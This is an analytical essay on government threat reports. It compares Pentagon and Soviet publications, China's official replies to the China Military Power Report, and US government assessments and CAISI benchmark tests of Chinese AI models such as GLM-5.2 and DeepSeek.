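The Soviet government answered in January 1982 with a glossy booklet of its own, *Whence the Threat to Peace*. It had 78 pages to the Pentagon's 99. The Press' *Rejoinder to Pentagon* (1982) describes maps of a Soviet Union almost under siege from American bases, ships and aircraft. The Soviet government claimed that NATO and the Warsaw Pact, the Soviet-led alliance, had "rough parity" in troops, aircraft, nuclear missiles and other weapons. It argued that Western Europe therefore didn't need the new American medium-range missiles.

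The State Department dismissed the booklet as repackaged propaganda. Time's *Battle of the Booklets* called many of its claims false but described it as a great advance in Soviet military propaganda. British officials took the booklet seriously enough that the Cabinet Office gave Prime Minister Thatcher a brief on it, with points to make in reply.

The claim of parity was partly right. In 1980 the CIA had also described the nuclear balance as "approximate nuclear parity", and by Garthoff's figures the United States had 9,200 long-range warheads that year and the Soviet Union had 6,000. The claim was much weaker for ground forces in Europe. In December 1988 Mikhail Gorbachev announced that he would withdraw six tank divisions and 5,000 tanks from Eastern Europe without asking NATO for anything in return. Garthoff describes this as giving up the Warsaw Pact's superior armoured striking force,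 which implies that the Pact had more than rough parity in tanks.

Each government could therefore make the other look threatening by choosing what to compare. The Pentagon concentrated on Soviet military totals and growth, while the Soviet booklet concentrated on the bases and forces around Soviet borders. The second booklet gave readers more claims but no neutral way to check either government's figures.

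### The China report under two presidents

The presidency changed between the 2024 and 2025 editions of the China report, which allows a different kind of test. The Pentagon published the 2024 edition a month before President Biden left office. At the time, Pentagon policy followed the 2022 National Defense Strategy, which called China the "pacing challenge", the rival against which the Pentagon should plan its forces. The 2025 edition, which the Trump administration published, does not use that phrase in its preface or executive summary.

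In the preface to the 2025 report, the Department of Defense praises relations with Beijing and promises a wider range of contacts with the PLA. It says the United States doesn't seek to "strangle, dominate, or humiliate China" and calls American interests in the region "scoped and reasonable". Some of this seems meant for Chinese readers. In the first chapter, the Department writes that Beijing believes both American parties want to contain China's rise, and the preface amounts to a denial of this.

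The executive summary, on the next page, is much harsher than the preface. In it, the Department describes a "historic military buildup" that has made the American homeland increasingly vulnerable. In the preface, the Department calls it "logical" that China's military power should grow as the country becomes richer, but in the summary it says the PLA serves an ambition to replace the United States as the world's most powerful nation. A rich country could build the same ships and missiles for either reason, so counting them can't show which explanation is right.

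The preface now frames relations with Beijing differently, but that is a separate question from how many missiles the PLA has. The estimates changed much less than the tone. The Department still projected that China would have more than 1,000 nuclear warheads by 2030, though it reported slower growth in the stockpile. Its range for China's military spending in 2024 came down, probably because it had changed how it converted yuan into dollars.

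Both of those changes make China look less threatening, as one would expect if a friendlier administration wanted smaller numbers. But the Department's judgement on Taiwan became more alarming, because it now argues that Beijing is trying to compel unification, not only to deter independence. The evidence that politics changed the estimates is therefore weak, although there is good evidence that it changed the preface.

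The 2025 edition also shows why political interest is hard to test as an explanation. The administration wanted calmer relations with Beijing, which was a reason to report a small threat, but it also wanted to deal with Beijing "from a position of military strength", which was a reason to report a large one. A critic who can cite either aim can explain any number the Pentagon publishes, so critics need to say before publication which way they expect the number to move.

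### Whether the incentive is strong enough to matter

A department that would receive more money if a threat were larger has a reason to choose the higher estimate, and secrecy makes the choice hard to check. The same would be true of a department reporting on a rival's AI. The people involved can sincerely believe the higher estimate, because the evidence is thin and nobody around them has a reason to argue for the lower one.

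The "missile gap" of the late 1950s fits this argument well. US Air Force intelligence consistently gave much higher estimates of Soviet long-range missiles than the other agencies. In June 1961 it thought the Soviet Union might have 1,150 by mid-1965. The actual number was 209. The Air Force would operate many of the American missiles built in response. The Army and Navy competed with the Air Force for money, and their intelligence branches gave the lowest estimates, which were closest to the truth.

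The CIA's estimates were also far too high, even though it had no missiles to buy. In August 1960 the national estimate allowed for up to 700 Soviet missiles by mid-1963. Garthoff attributes this kind of error partly to deliberate caution. Analysts thought an underestimate could lead to defeat, while an overestimate would only mean spending too much on defense. From 1974 to 1986, every annual estimate overstated how quickly the Soviet Union would modernize its long-range nuclear forces.

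Caution and self-interest both push estimates up, so a high estimate alone isn't enough to tell which was at work. But caution should raise everyone's estimates, while self-interest should have the most effect on the estimates of people who stand to gain, and should make those people slower to accept good news. The Air Force's missile estimates and Weinberger's silence about the spending figures look more like self-interest, while the CIA's long run of overestimates looks more like caution.

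The Soviet arms industry had the same incentive. Podvig finds that it used Reagan's missile defence programme to promote its own projects, although Soviet experts doubted that the technology would work soon. The industry argued for one anti-satellite weapon by saying that it had to build what the Americans were building, an argument that had worked before. In 1989 the Pentagon cited Soviet anti-satellite capability when it requested $94.5 million for similar weapons.

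Defenders of public threat reports reply that others will catch an exaggeration. Congress did help correct the spending estimates. Senator William Proxmire, a critic of the Pentagon, released a CIA study showing the slowdown. The Pentagon then called a press conference to deny that the CIA and DIA disagreed, but the press conference made their disagreement public, according to *CIA, Defense Unit Differ on Soviet Arms Budget*. The auditors' classified reports were not ready until September 1992, nine months after the Soviet Union dissolved.

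Outside experts can also help, but they don't always prevent exaggeration. In 1976 the CIA let a panel of outside critics, known as Team B, write a rival estimate of Soviet aims and forces. Team B predicted 500 Backfire bombers by 1984, more than double the true number, and Garthoff judges that nearly all its criticisms of the official estimate were wrong. The government had picked people who already thought the official estimates were too low. The visitors to Sary Shagan leaned the other way, since a group that favoured arms control had organized the trip, but they brought back measurements that others could examine.

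The visitors also needed Soviet permission and arrived four years after the Pentagon's claim. Outsiders can now use commercial satellite images to check the China report's claims about silos much sooner than anyone could check the claims about lasers in *Soviet Military Power*.

Being caught wrong seems to have had few consequences. The Los Angeles Times described the Pentagon as clearly embarrassed by the visit to Sary Shagan, but the Pentagon kept its estimate. In 1982, CIA analysts noticed that the projections of Soviet forces were consistently too high. In 1986, the head of the CIA's Soviet office proposed acknowledging this in a footnote to that year's national estimate. The proposal failed, and the overestimates continued.

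DIA defends its booklets by saying that they told the public about a real danger the Soviet government was hiding. This defence has considerable merit. Thomas Cochran, who led the visit to Sary Shagan, told a Soviet reporter that the trip would have been unnecessary if Moscow had published the kind of data Washington did. A government that keeps secrets leaves room for worst-case guesses and is partly to blame for them.

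The Soviet case shows that a government can publish many accurate counts and still mislead by what it compares and what it leaves out. It doesn't show how often this happens, and it is a poor basis for guessing how far the China report exaggerates, if it does at all. Weinberger chose to publish *Soviet Military Power*, whereas Congress requires the China report, and the Pentagon has used the China report to disclose Chinese corruption and slower warhead growth. The spending estimates for 2024 are the closest thing to a controlled test, because the Pentagon made them under two presidents, but it appears to have changed its method between them, which makes the comparison unreliable. A better test would be possible if a future administration more hostile to Beijing used the 2025 method again and published its calculations.

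## How China's government answers the report

China's government answers the China Military Power Report mostly through spokespeople, whereas the Soviet government answered *Soviet Military Power* with a booklet of its own. The foreign ministry usually takes a question about a new edition at its press briefing the next day, and the defence ministry follows with its own reply. The defence ministry took 12 days to reply in 2020, seven in 2022, six in 2023, three in 2024 and two in 2025.

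Beijing sometimes answers an edition more than twice, and it replied to the 2024 edition at least four times in eight days. In one of the extra replies, the office that handles Taiwan policy accused the Pentagon of inciting Taiwan to buy weapons, according to Global Times' *No one should underestimate China's ability to safeguard sovereignty, territorial integrity* (2024). Xinhua's *Beijing* (2024) reported the other, in which a defence spokesman blamed only the United States for difficulties in military contacts.

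### What the replies do

The table below sorts eight replies from the two ministries to the 2020, 2023, 2024 and 2025 editions, and isn't a complete list. Wu Qian's 2020 statement comes from Zhao's *US blasted for report on Chinese military* (2020) and CGTN's *China lodges solemn representations with U.S. for its report on Chinese military* (2020). His 2023 statement comes from Jiang's *China slams US report on its military for ignoring facts, fabricating falsehoods* (2023). Zhang Xiaogang's two replies come from Global Times' *China's defense ministry slams Pentagon report on China's military development* (2024) and Xinhua's *Defense ministry denounces US report hyping 'China military threat'* (2025). The foreign ministry publishes transcripts of its briefings.

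| Date | Speaker and ministry | Rejects the Pentagon's right to comment or publish | Denies a hostile motive | Says the US wants an excuse for its own forces | Points to US forces, policies or wars | Disputes a specific claim |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sept 13, 2020 | Wu Qian, defence | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Oct 20, 2023 | Mao Ning, foreign | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
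| Oct 25, 2023 | Wu Qian, defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dec 19, 2024 | Lin Jian, foreign | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dec 21, 2024 | Zhang Xiaogang, defence | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Dec 23, 2025 | Lin Jian, foreign | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Dec 25, 2025 | Lin Jian, foreign | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Dec 25, 2025 | Zhang Xiaogang, defence | Yes | Yes | No | No | No |
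| Total | | 7 | 8 | 6 | 5 | 1 |

None of the speakers gave a figure for Chinese forces or spending, so outsiders cannot use their replies to correct the report's numbers. In 2023 Wu did give figures about the United States, including claims that it had more than 800 overseas bases and had been at peace for only 16 of its more than 240 years.

Some of the sorting is a matter of judgement. For example, Wu complained in 2020 about what the Pentagon wrote on defence spending, nuclear policy and the Communist Party's relationship with the PLA. The table doesn't count this as disputing a specific claim, because he didn't say which statements were wrong. English versions of the replies also differ. In Zhao's version, Wu blames American wars for more than 800,000 deaths and tens of millions of people losing their homes, while in CGTN's he blames them for 800,000 "casualties" and "millions" displaced.

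China's one specific dispute with the report came before the Pentagon had published the 2025 edition. Reuters had seen a draft and asked Foreign Ministry spokesperson Lin Jian about its claims that China had probably loaded more than 100 missiles into its new silos and had no desire for arms control talks. Lin did not address the missiles. He said he wasn't familiar with the draft, but pointed out that China takes part in reviews of the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in meetings of the five nuclear-weapon states the treaty recognizes, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 23, 2025* (2025). This answers the arms control claim, but only partly, since Beijing had suspended its nuclear talks with Washington in July 2024 over arms sales to Taiwan.

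Two days later an RT journalist asked him about the Pentagon's judgement that China probably wanted to use calmer relations with India to keep India from moving closer to the United States. Lin accused the Pentagon of sowing discord and said the border was "generally stable" (China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs, *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 25, 2025*, 2025). He therefore agreed with the Pentagon that the border was calm and objected only to the motive it attributed to China.

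The timing of the 2025 edition doesn't fit well with the charge that the Pentagon publishes the report to justify its own forces, though *Soviet Military Power* shows that the charge is plausible. *The season for speculation* (Liang, 2026), a commentary in the state-run Beijing Review, notes that the Senate had already passed that year's defence authorization act on December 17, six days before the Pentagon published the report. Liang concludes that the budget response will come a year late. A department that wanted the report to win money would normally publish it before the vote.

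Some of the spokespeople's claims can be checked. Wu said in 2023 that the People's Republic had never started a war or occupied an inch of another country's land. That is hard to reconcile with China's 1979 invasion of Vietnam, which Beijing calls a counterattack in self-defence. Mao, Zhang Xiaogang and Lin have all said that the United States has the world's largest nuclear arsenal. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) gives FAS estimates of about 3,700 warheads for the United States and about 4,300 for Russia. The American arsenal is the largest only if one counts just the warheads deployed with missiles or at bomber bases, and then by a narrow margin.

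### When journalists ask whether a number is true

In November 2022, AFP asked Chinese Foreign Ministry spokesperson Zhao Lijian whether the Pentagon's projection of 1,500 warheads was accurate and whether China planned to have that many. Zhao replied that Washington was looking for a pretext to expand its own arsenal and that China's nuclear policy was "consistent and clear", according to the ministry's *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on November 30, 2022* (2022).

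The defence ministry replied on December 6. Its spokesman, Tan Kefei, called the report an "old trick" and accused the Pentagon of groundless speculation, according to PLA Daily's *China resolutely opposes 2022 Pentagon report on Chinese military* (2022). The Associated Press's *China blasts U.S. report, reiterates 'no 1st use' nuke policy* (2022) noted that Tan did not directly address the alleged nuclear buildup.

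A year later, AFP asked whether it was true that China had more than 500 warheads and would have over 1,000 by 2030. In China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Mao Ning's Regular Press Conference on October 20, 2023* (2023), Mao called the report "nonfactual and biased". If she meant that the figure of 500 was wrong, the true number could have been lower or higher, such as 300 or 700.

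China's government responds in much the same way when an estimate also comes from a non-American source. In October 2024, a questioner cited both American intelligence and SIPRI, a Swedish institute. Zhang Xiaogang answered only about Washington, which he said holds a "flashlight" to examine others but not itself, according to *The US Holds a 'Flashlight' only to Check out on Others* (China's Ministry of National Defense, 2024).

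Spokespeople also reject the report when Beijing has already confirmed part of it. When AFP asked in December 2024 about the corruption that the Pentagon had described in the PLA, Lin did not mention corruption and said the report "lays little emphasis on truth", according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Lin Jian's Regular Press Conference on December 19, 2024* (2024). Six months earlier, the Communist Party had announced that it was expelling two former defence ministers for taking bribes. So a spokesperson's rejection of the whole report doesn't show that Beijing thinks every finding is false.

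At the same briefing, Lin did deny something specific. AFP asked him about secret Chinese police stations abroad, mentioning that a man accused of running one in New York had just pleaded guilty to harassing dissidents for the Chinese government. Lin said that such stations "do not exist". A specific denial can be doubtful too, but it at least commits the government to a claim that others can check.

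### How much a denial should change anyone's mind

A denial from Beijing is useful evidence against a Pentagon estimate only if Beijing would be less likely to issue it when the estimate was right. Suppose someone thinks an estimate has a 70% chance of being roughly correct, and suppose Beijing would reject a wrong estimate every time and a correct one 98% of the time. After hearing the denial, that person should put the chance at 0.686/0.986, or about 69.6%, which is almost the same as before.

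The 98% figure is invented, but a high number seems right. Lin said he wasn't familiar with the draft of the 2025 edition but still dismissed it as "the same story told and retold," so his reply can't have depended much on its contents.

For the same reason, the lack of a specific denial doesn't amount to an admission. China would give up more by publishing a figure or inviting outsiders to look, as the Soviets did at Sary Shagan, so either would be better evidence.

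### Which phrases are standard

China's replies to Japan's defence white paper in August 2026 help show which parts of its replies to the Pentagon are routine. Japan had called China's military activities its greatest strategic challenge ever. Chen Xi replied for the defence ministry (Xinhua, *Chinese defense spokesperson slams "China threat" rhetoric*, 2026), and Lin replied for the foreign ministry a day later (Xinhua, *China slams Japan's new defense white paper*, 2026).

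| Element of the reply | To the Pentagon | To Japan in 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| "Strong dissatisfaction and firm opposition" | Yes | Yes |
| The other government is hyping a "China threat" | Yes | Yes |
| It wants an excuse for its own buildup | Yes | Yes |
| It is interfering in China's internal affairs, especially over Taiwan | Yes | Yes |
| China's defence policy is defensive | Yes | Yes |
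| Wars in Iraq and Syria, overseas bases, "hegemony" | Yes | No |
| The largest nuclear arsenal and a policy of first use | Yes | No |
| A demand to stop issuing such reports | Yes | No |
| Wartime aggression, the constitution and "remilitarization" | No | Yes |
| The disputed Diaoyu islands, which Japan calls the Senkakus | No | Yes |

The first five elements would fit almost any foreign report on the PLA, so they give little information about any particular one. China's government also uses some of them when it isn't answering a report. In June 2026 a foreign ministry spokesman said that China's military development "does not target any country", according to Xinhua's *China's military development targets no country* (2026), and Wu had said nearly the same in 2023.

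In the rest of its replies, China's government mostly criticises its critics. It brings up Japan's wartime history, and the United States' wars and nuclear weapons. When American intelligence agencies published their yearly threat assessment in 2025, China's defence ministry replied that smearing China would not help the United States lose its label as an empire of hacking, according to Xinhua's *Beijing* (2025). These accusations may be fair, but they don't help anyone estimate the size of China's forces.

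### What China does publish

China's government chooses which facts about its armed forces to publish, and when. Its most regular disclosure is the defence budget it announces each March. It also issued ten general defence white papers between 1998 and 2019, at first about every two years.

A few of China's defence white papers contained numbers that outsiders could use. In the April 2013 paper, the government put the army's mobile combat units at 850,000 people, the navy at 235,000 and the air force at 398,000. In the 2019 paper, it divided the defence budgets for 2010 to 2017 into personnel, training and maintenance, and equipment. Equipment took about 41% of the 2017 budget, or 429 billion yuan. But that category combines research, purchases and repairs, so it doesn't show how much China spent on new weapons.

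The November 2025 white paper on arms control is the most relevant to the warhead estimates. Lin called it a "full overview" of China's nuclear policy and its position on disarmament, neither of which is an inventory of warheads.

Beijing also shows off weapons when it wants other governments to notice them. At a parade in September 2025, the PLA displayed land-, submarine- and air-launched nuclear missiles together for the first time. Outsiders learned about the types of missiles on display, but not how many China has.

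### The case for keeping the numbers secret

There is a reasonable argument for China's secrecy. China says it will never use nuclear weapons first, so its weapons have to survive an attack to deter one. If the size of the arsenal is secret, an attacker can't be sure it has found every weapon.

Suppose an attacker has located 200 Chinese warheads and can destroy 95% of them. If China has published a total of 200, the attacker can expect about 10 to survive. If China keeps the total secret and it could be 300, as many as 110 could survive, and attacking becomes much more dangerous. The United States has 3,700 warheads, some of them on submarines at sea, so it gives up much less by publishing its total.

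Chinese officials add that countries with far more weapons should cut first. Lin said in December 2025 that the United States must make a "drastic and substantive cut" to create the conditions for other nuclear powers to join in. He did not say how deep the cut would have to be. The United States would have to give up about 83% of its stockpile to match China's estimated 620 warheads. The same principle would apply to Russia, but none of the speakers in the eight replies called on it to cut.

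US officials respond that China's behaviour no longer matches its words. After the 2021 edition, State Department spokesman Ned Price called for dialogue and said the buildup suggested that Beijing was abandoning its doctrine of "limited deterrence", as Janes' *US State Department calls on China to join dialogue* reported. A year later, Secretary of State Antony Blinken complained of a "rapid, opaque military build-up". Zhao Lijian replied that American comments were not based on facts, according to China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Foreign Ministry Spokesperson Zhao Lijian's Regular Press Conference on December 2, 2022* (2022). Erickson (2022) writes in *Under Xi's Command* that Beijing refuses even to acknowledge its buildup.

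The American side has the stronger argument about the word "minimum". Chinese spokespeople said in 2023, 2024 and 2025 that China keeps its nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. The Pentagon's estimate of China's warheads has tripled since 2020. China could coherently argue that the minimum has risen, for instance because American missile defences improved. But Beijing hasn't said what the minimum is or what would change it, so its claim is as consistent with 200 warheads as with 1,000.

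The promise not to use nuclear weapons first is harder to judge. The Pentagon thinks the missiles in the new silos are very likely meant to be launched on warning of an attack, before the enemy's warheads land. That would still be a second strike in Beijing's sense, provided the warning was correct. The defence ministry says the promise applies "at any time and under any circumstances", but in 2023 Mao said only that countries which don't "use or threaten to use" nuclear weapons against China need not worry about China's. Read literally, that doesn't reassure countries that threaten to use them. It was probably loose phrasing, since the foreign ministry had returned to the usual wording by 2025.

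The case for secrecy also weakens as the arsenal grows. Arms Control Today's *China Continues Nuclear Buildup* put the American stockpile at roughly 3,800 warheads in 2023, more than seven times the Pentagon's estimate for China. The American stockpile is now about six times as large as China's, and would be less than four times as large if China had 1,000 warheads. China could publish its total from ten years ago without telling an attacker much about its current one. Continued secrecy also encourages worst-case guesses, as Soviet secrecy did.

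### Chinese reports on American forces

In December 2024 Ely Ratner, then the Pentagon's assistant secretary for the Indo-Pacific, imagined a foreign country writing a "U.S. military power report". According to a Department of Defense transcript, he said it would describe how much the United States had strengthened its position in the region.

Chinese writers have produced less flattering reports on American forces. A government-backed institute in Hainan published studies of the American military presence in the Asia-Pacific in 2016 and 2020. A Beijing research group, the South China Sea Strategic Situation Probing Initiative, publishes a yearly account of American military activity in those waters, which it calls "incomplete" and bases largely on the public tracking signals of ships and aircraft. In February 2023 the foreign ministry published *US Hegemony and Its Perils*, which has a section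 on American military power but is more an accusation than an assessment.

The Chinese government does not seem to publish an annual report on American forces comparable to the Pentagon's report on China's. But since 2000 its State Council Information Office has regularly published a report on human rights in the United States, in reply to the State Department's reports on China.

One likely reason is that the US government already publishes so much about its military. Anyone can read the American defence budget line by line, and in 2024 the government disclosed that it had 3,748 nuclear warheads as of September 2023. A Chinese estimate of that number would add nothing, and it might lead readers to ask how many warheads China has.

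### Whether the report has made China disclose more

China published its first general defence white paper in 1998, two years before the Pentagon's first edition, so the report can't have prompted China to start publishing them. The report hasn't kept China publishing them regularly either. Although the Pentagon kept publishing almost every year, China waited four years after its 2015 white paper to publish the next, and it appears to have published none since that 2019 paper.

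The figures on troops in 2013 and on spending in 2019 are better candidates, because the Pentagon had long complained about secrecy on both. But Japan and other governments had complained too. China also agreed in 2007 to report its military spending to the United Nations, as many countries do, which is another possible explanation for the later figures. Beijing may find reporting to the United Nations easier to accept than correcting an American document.

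The most convincing evidence that the report prompts Chinese disclosures would be an internal Chinese document or an official's memoir that gave the report as a reason for releasing information. The report would also be a plausible cause if Beijing repeatedly published new figures on subjects soon after the Pentagon covered them, but not on similar subjects the Pentagon did not cover. However, there are so few disclosures to compare that even a real effect would be hard to tell from coincidence.

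The report could also lead Chinese officials to disclose less, if they expect the Pentagon to use each new figure to work out others. And Beijing may be content for the Pentagon to tell the world that China's arsenal is growing fast, because this helps to deter an attack without China having to confirm a number.

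## What US government reports and tests say about Chinese AI

US officials have two main ways of judging China's AI. They can collect clues about companies, chips and weapons and report what they infer, as the Defense Department does with the PLA. They can also run a Chinese AI model on their own computers and give it problems to solve. Nobody can test a Chinese missile this way, but it works for AI because several Chinese companies release open-weight models, whose trained parameters (the "weights") anyone can download.

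### What the Pentagon wrote about chips

The Department of Defense writes in the 2025 edition that limited access to AI accelerators, the chips used to train and run AI models, held back China's AI sector in 2024. It says China is trying to get around the shortage in at least five ways.

| Way round the shortage | Example | Source named | Date given |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Getting more out of weaker chips | The AI company DeepSeek improved the performance of its older Nvidia chips | A DeepSeek paper | Mid-2024 |
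| Stockpiling | DeepSeek and its parent company hold about 50,000 Nvidia "Hopper" chips; Huawei stored about a year's supply of memory chips | None | Before export controls |
| Evading export controls | Huawei used shell companies to get about two million chip dies from TSMC in Taiwan | None | After export controls |
| Making chips in China | Chinese companies intend to bring 70% of the supply chain home | Huawei's founder | By 2028 |
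| Acquiring staff and designs from leading chip companies, legally or not | None | None | None |

The Department names a source for only two of these examples, and both times the source is a Chinese company describing its own work or plans. It gives no source for the two most striking numbers, DeepSeek's 50,000 chips and Huawei's two million dies. None of the five entries includes a word such as "likely" to indicate probability. "Approximately" means that a number is rounded, but doesn't indicate how sure the Department is of it. The dates are also vague, because Washington has tightened its chip controls several times since October 2022 and the Department doesn't say which round it means.

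The training power behind the DeepSeek figure also depends on which chips the Department counted. The Department describes the 50,000 chips only as "of various types". Nvidia designed one Hopper chip, the H20, to comply with American export rules, and it has only about 15% of the H100's speed for the calculations used in training. If all 50,000 were H20s, they would have the training power of about 7,500 H100s. The real mix is presumably somewhere between all H20s and all H100s, but readers can't tell where.

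Two million dies would make at most one million of Huawei's 910C accelerators, because each accelerator uses two. A die is the piece of silicon that does the calculating, and Huawei has to package it with fast memory before it is useful. The example also doesn't quite support the Department's claim that Chinese companies are trying to obtain foreign accelerators, including Nvidia's latest Blackwell generation, because Huawei designed these dies itself and got a Taiwanese company to make them.

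### Weapons and language models

The Department is much less impressed by the AI in Chinese weapons. It writes that several unmanned systems China advertised as using AI generally still needed people to program fixed targets in advance, fly them remotely or give them extensive instructions. At the 2024 Zhuhai Airshow, Chinese companies displayed a model of a two-seat fighter that could control accompanying drones, along with launchers for drone swarms. The Department judged that the advertised AI features were either "aspirational" claims about the future or "modest" abilities for narrow tasks.

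This is a sensible reading of an arms fair, where companies have an incentive to exaggerate. It could still underestimate the PLA, which may keep its best systems away from foreign visitors. But here, as with the slowdown in warheads, the Department did not choose the most alarming reading. In the executive summary, the Department says only that China "continues to accelerate" its development of military AI. China could be accelerating from a low base, but someone who read only the summary would not learn that the base was low.

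The Department writes that in 2024 Chinese companies and universities "narrowed the performance gap" with the leading American language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. In that passage it doesn't name a model or a test, or give the size of the gap. Another part of the US government had published a test of DeepSeek's models three months earlier, which the Department could have cited.

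DefenseScoop featured this passage in the headline of its article, *New Pentagon report on China’s military notes Beijing’s progress on LLMs*. The Department credited the progress to the commercial and academic sectors, not to the government or the PLA. It thinks the PLA has channels for adopting civilian AI, such as research funds and state laboratories, but the existence of these channels doesn't prove that the PLA has adopted it.

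The PLA's own writers provide better evidence of its needs. According to DefenseScoop, the Department reported in the 2024 edition that Chinese military researchers had complained of having too few staff with the foreign languages and cultural knowledge to write convincing propaganda. Language models could make up for that shortage. The complaint is more believable than a claim at an airshow because it admits a weakness.

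The Department uses words of probability about AI mostly when it makes predictions. It writes that commercial AI will "probably" improve the PLA's abilities in cyberspace, and that better chips will "almost certainly" underpin its plans for AI-assisted warfare. Neither prediction has a date or a quantity, so nobody will be able to score them for accuracy.

### Three more reports to Congress and the public

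The *Annual Threat Assessment of the U.S. Intelligence Community* (2026) comes from the Office of the Director of National Intelligence (ODNI), which coordinates the American intelligence agencies. It covers AI in about a page, under "technological challenges", and its foreword says AI is expected to have a significant impact on national security. It also states that its information runs to March 14, 2026, which helps readers judge how current it is. The Pentagon's AI passages, for example, mostly describe 2024 but came out at the end of 2025, by which time DeepSeek had released at least three newer models.

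The U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2026 Annual Report to Congress* (2026) followed on November 18. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China. One of the report's ten chapters is on China's "bid to control the AI stack from wafer to weights", or from silicon to finished models. This is a different subject from the performance gap, because China could supply much of the world's AI with models that are six months out of date if they were cheap enough.

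The House Homeland Security Committee and the House's Select Committee on the Chinese Communist Party published a joint report the same month. The committees find that much of China's "apparent progress" rests on abilities extracted from American models. They cite federal investigations that found Chinese developers using fraudulent accounts to collect American models' answers on a large scale. By contrast, the Pentagon's five methods all concern chips, and copying American models is not among them. The two reports cover different periods, so the committees may have had newer evidence.

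The committees' chairmen also write that Chinese models can no longer be assumed to be "safely six months behind" in critical areas, particularly cybersecurity. Their evidence comes partly from an unnamed American developer, evidently Anthropic, which competes with the Chinese company in question, and they are arguing for measures against Chinese models. But their claim is more precise than the Pentagon's "narrowed" and can be compared with test results.

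### How the government tests Chinese models

The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's National Institute of Standards and Technology, has tested Chinese models since 2025. It mostly uses benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks that a grader can score. The results below come from CAISI's announcement about DeepSeek, its findings on Kimi K2 Thinking, Digital Watch's *DeepSeek V4 trails US frontier by eight months, according to CAISI evaluation*, and the documents discussed below.

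| Chinese model | Date of CAISI's work | Main subject | Main result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| DeepSeek R1, R1-0528 and V3.1 | September 2025 | Performance, cost, security and adoption | Behind American models on all four |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | After its release in November 2025 | Cyber, software, science and mathematics | The best Chinese model at its release, but only modestly better than DeepSeek V3.1 |
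| DeepSeek V4 Pro | April 2026 | Overall ability | About eight months behind |
| GLM-5.2 | July 2026 | Overall ability, security and safeguards | About six months behind overall, four in cyber |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | Cyber only | Better than GLM-5.2, far below the best American models |
| GLM-5.3 | September 2026 | Cyber only | The most cyber-capable open-weight model |

In the 2025 test, CAISI compared the three DeepSeek models with OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss and Anthropic's Opus 4 on 19 benchmarks, according to CADE's *US evaluation finds security and performance gaps in DeepSeek AI models*. "Adoption" is an odd item in such a list because no benchmark measures how many people use a model, which depends on price, marketing and habit as well as ability.

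CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai’s GLM-5.2* (2026) shows how the later tests work. Z.ai, a Beijing company also known as Zhipu, released GLM-5.2 on June 16, 2026. CAISI downloaded the weights and ran the model on its own cloud servers, so Z.ai couldn't see the questions or alter the model during the test. CAISI used the settings Z.ai recommended, then reproduced two of Z.ai's published scores to make sure it hadn't accidentally handicapped the model.

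CAISI combines the benchmarks into one score using item response theory, a method from educational testing. It estimates the difficulty of each task and the ability of each model together, from the pattern of successes and failures. A model that scores 400 points more than another has ten times the odds of solving a given task. If the weaker model has a 50% chance of solving it, or odds of 1 to 1, the stronger model has odds of 10 to 1, or a 91% chance. A 200-point lead multiplies the odds by about 3.2, which raises a 50% chance to 76%.

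The lag in months is the time between the release dates of comparable models. CAISI found that GLM-5.2 was about as capable overall as GPT-5.2, which OpenAI had released six months earlier, in December 2025. In cyber tasks it was similar to Anthropic's Opus 4.6, from February 2026, so the lag was about four months. These figures apply to the day GLM-5.2 was released. Without a better Chinese model, the overall lag would have grown to eight months by mid-August. Two estimates of the gap can therefore differ simply because they were made at different times.

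### The gap depends on the test

The scores on individual benchmarks, in percent, vary far more than a single lag in months suggests. Opus 4.8 and Mythos Preview are Anthropic models.

| Benchmark | GLM-5.2 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Opus 4.8 | GPT-5.5 | Mythos Preview |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ExploitBench (attacking a web browser's code) | 21.4 | Not tested | 38.1 | 40.7 | 57.2 |
| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 41.7 | 43.8 | 60.7 | 78.0 | 80.1 |
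| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software faults) | 75.3 | 73.6 | 87.1 | 81.0 | 89.6 |
| FrontierScience (hard science problems) | 74.5 | 73.5 | 79.5 | 79.0 | 83.0 |
| SMT 2025 (high-school competition mathematics) | 97.8 | 95.7 | 95.7 | 98.7 | 95.0 |

GLM-5.2 is within a point of the best American model on the mathematics test but 36 points behind on ExploitBench. The mathematics problems have become too easy to tell good models apart, so an average that includes many such tests will make the gap look small. *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the state-run China Daily, puts the gap at around 3%, the lowest on record. That figure and a six-month lag could both be correct.

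Scores also depend on how the evaluator prompts the model. GLM-5.2 scored 5–10% lower on the mathematics tests without a prompt that Z.ai supplied. That drop is larger than the gap between GLM-5.2 and any of the American models on those tests. CAISI used the prompt, which was fair to Z.ai, but another evaluator could leave it out and honestly report a larger gap.

Z.ai does not directly dispute anything in the table, but it rated GLM-5.2 more highly, placing the model's coding ability roughly between Opus 4.7 and Opus 4.8. CAISI found it significantly weaker than the older Opus 4.6 on PortBench, a test that CAISI wrote and has not published.

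A good reason to keep a test private is that companies can train on public benchmarks, deliberately or by accident, and then a high score shows memory more than ability. But outsiders can't rerun a private test, and this disagreement depends on the only one of the nine capability benchmarks that they can't check. Training on the questions may have raised Z.ai's public scores, but it is unlikely to explain the whole gap, because ExploitBench is public and GLM-5.2 trailed Mythos Preview by even more on it.

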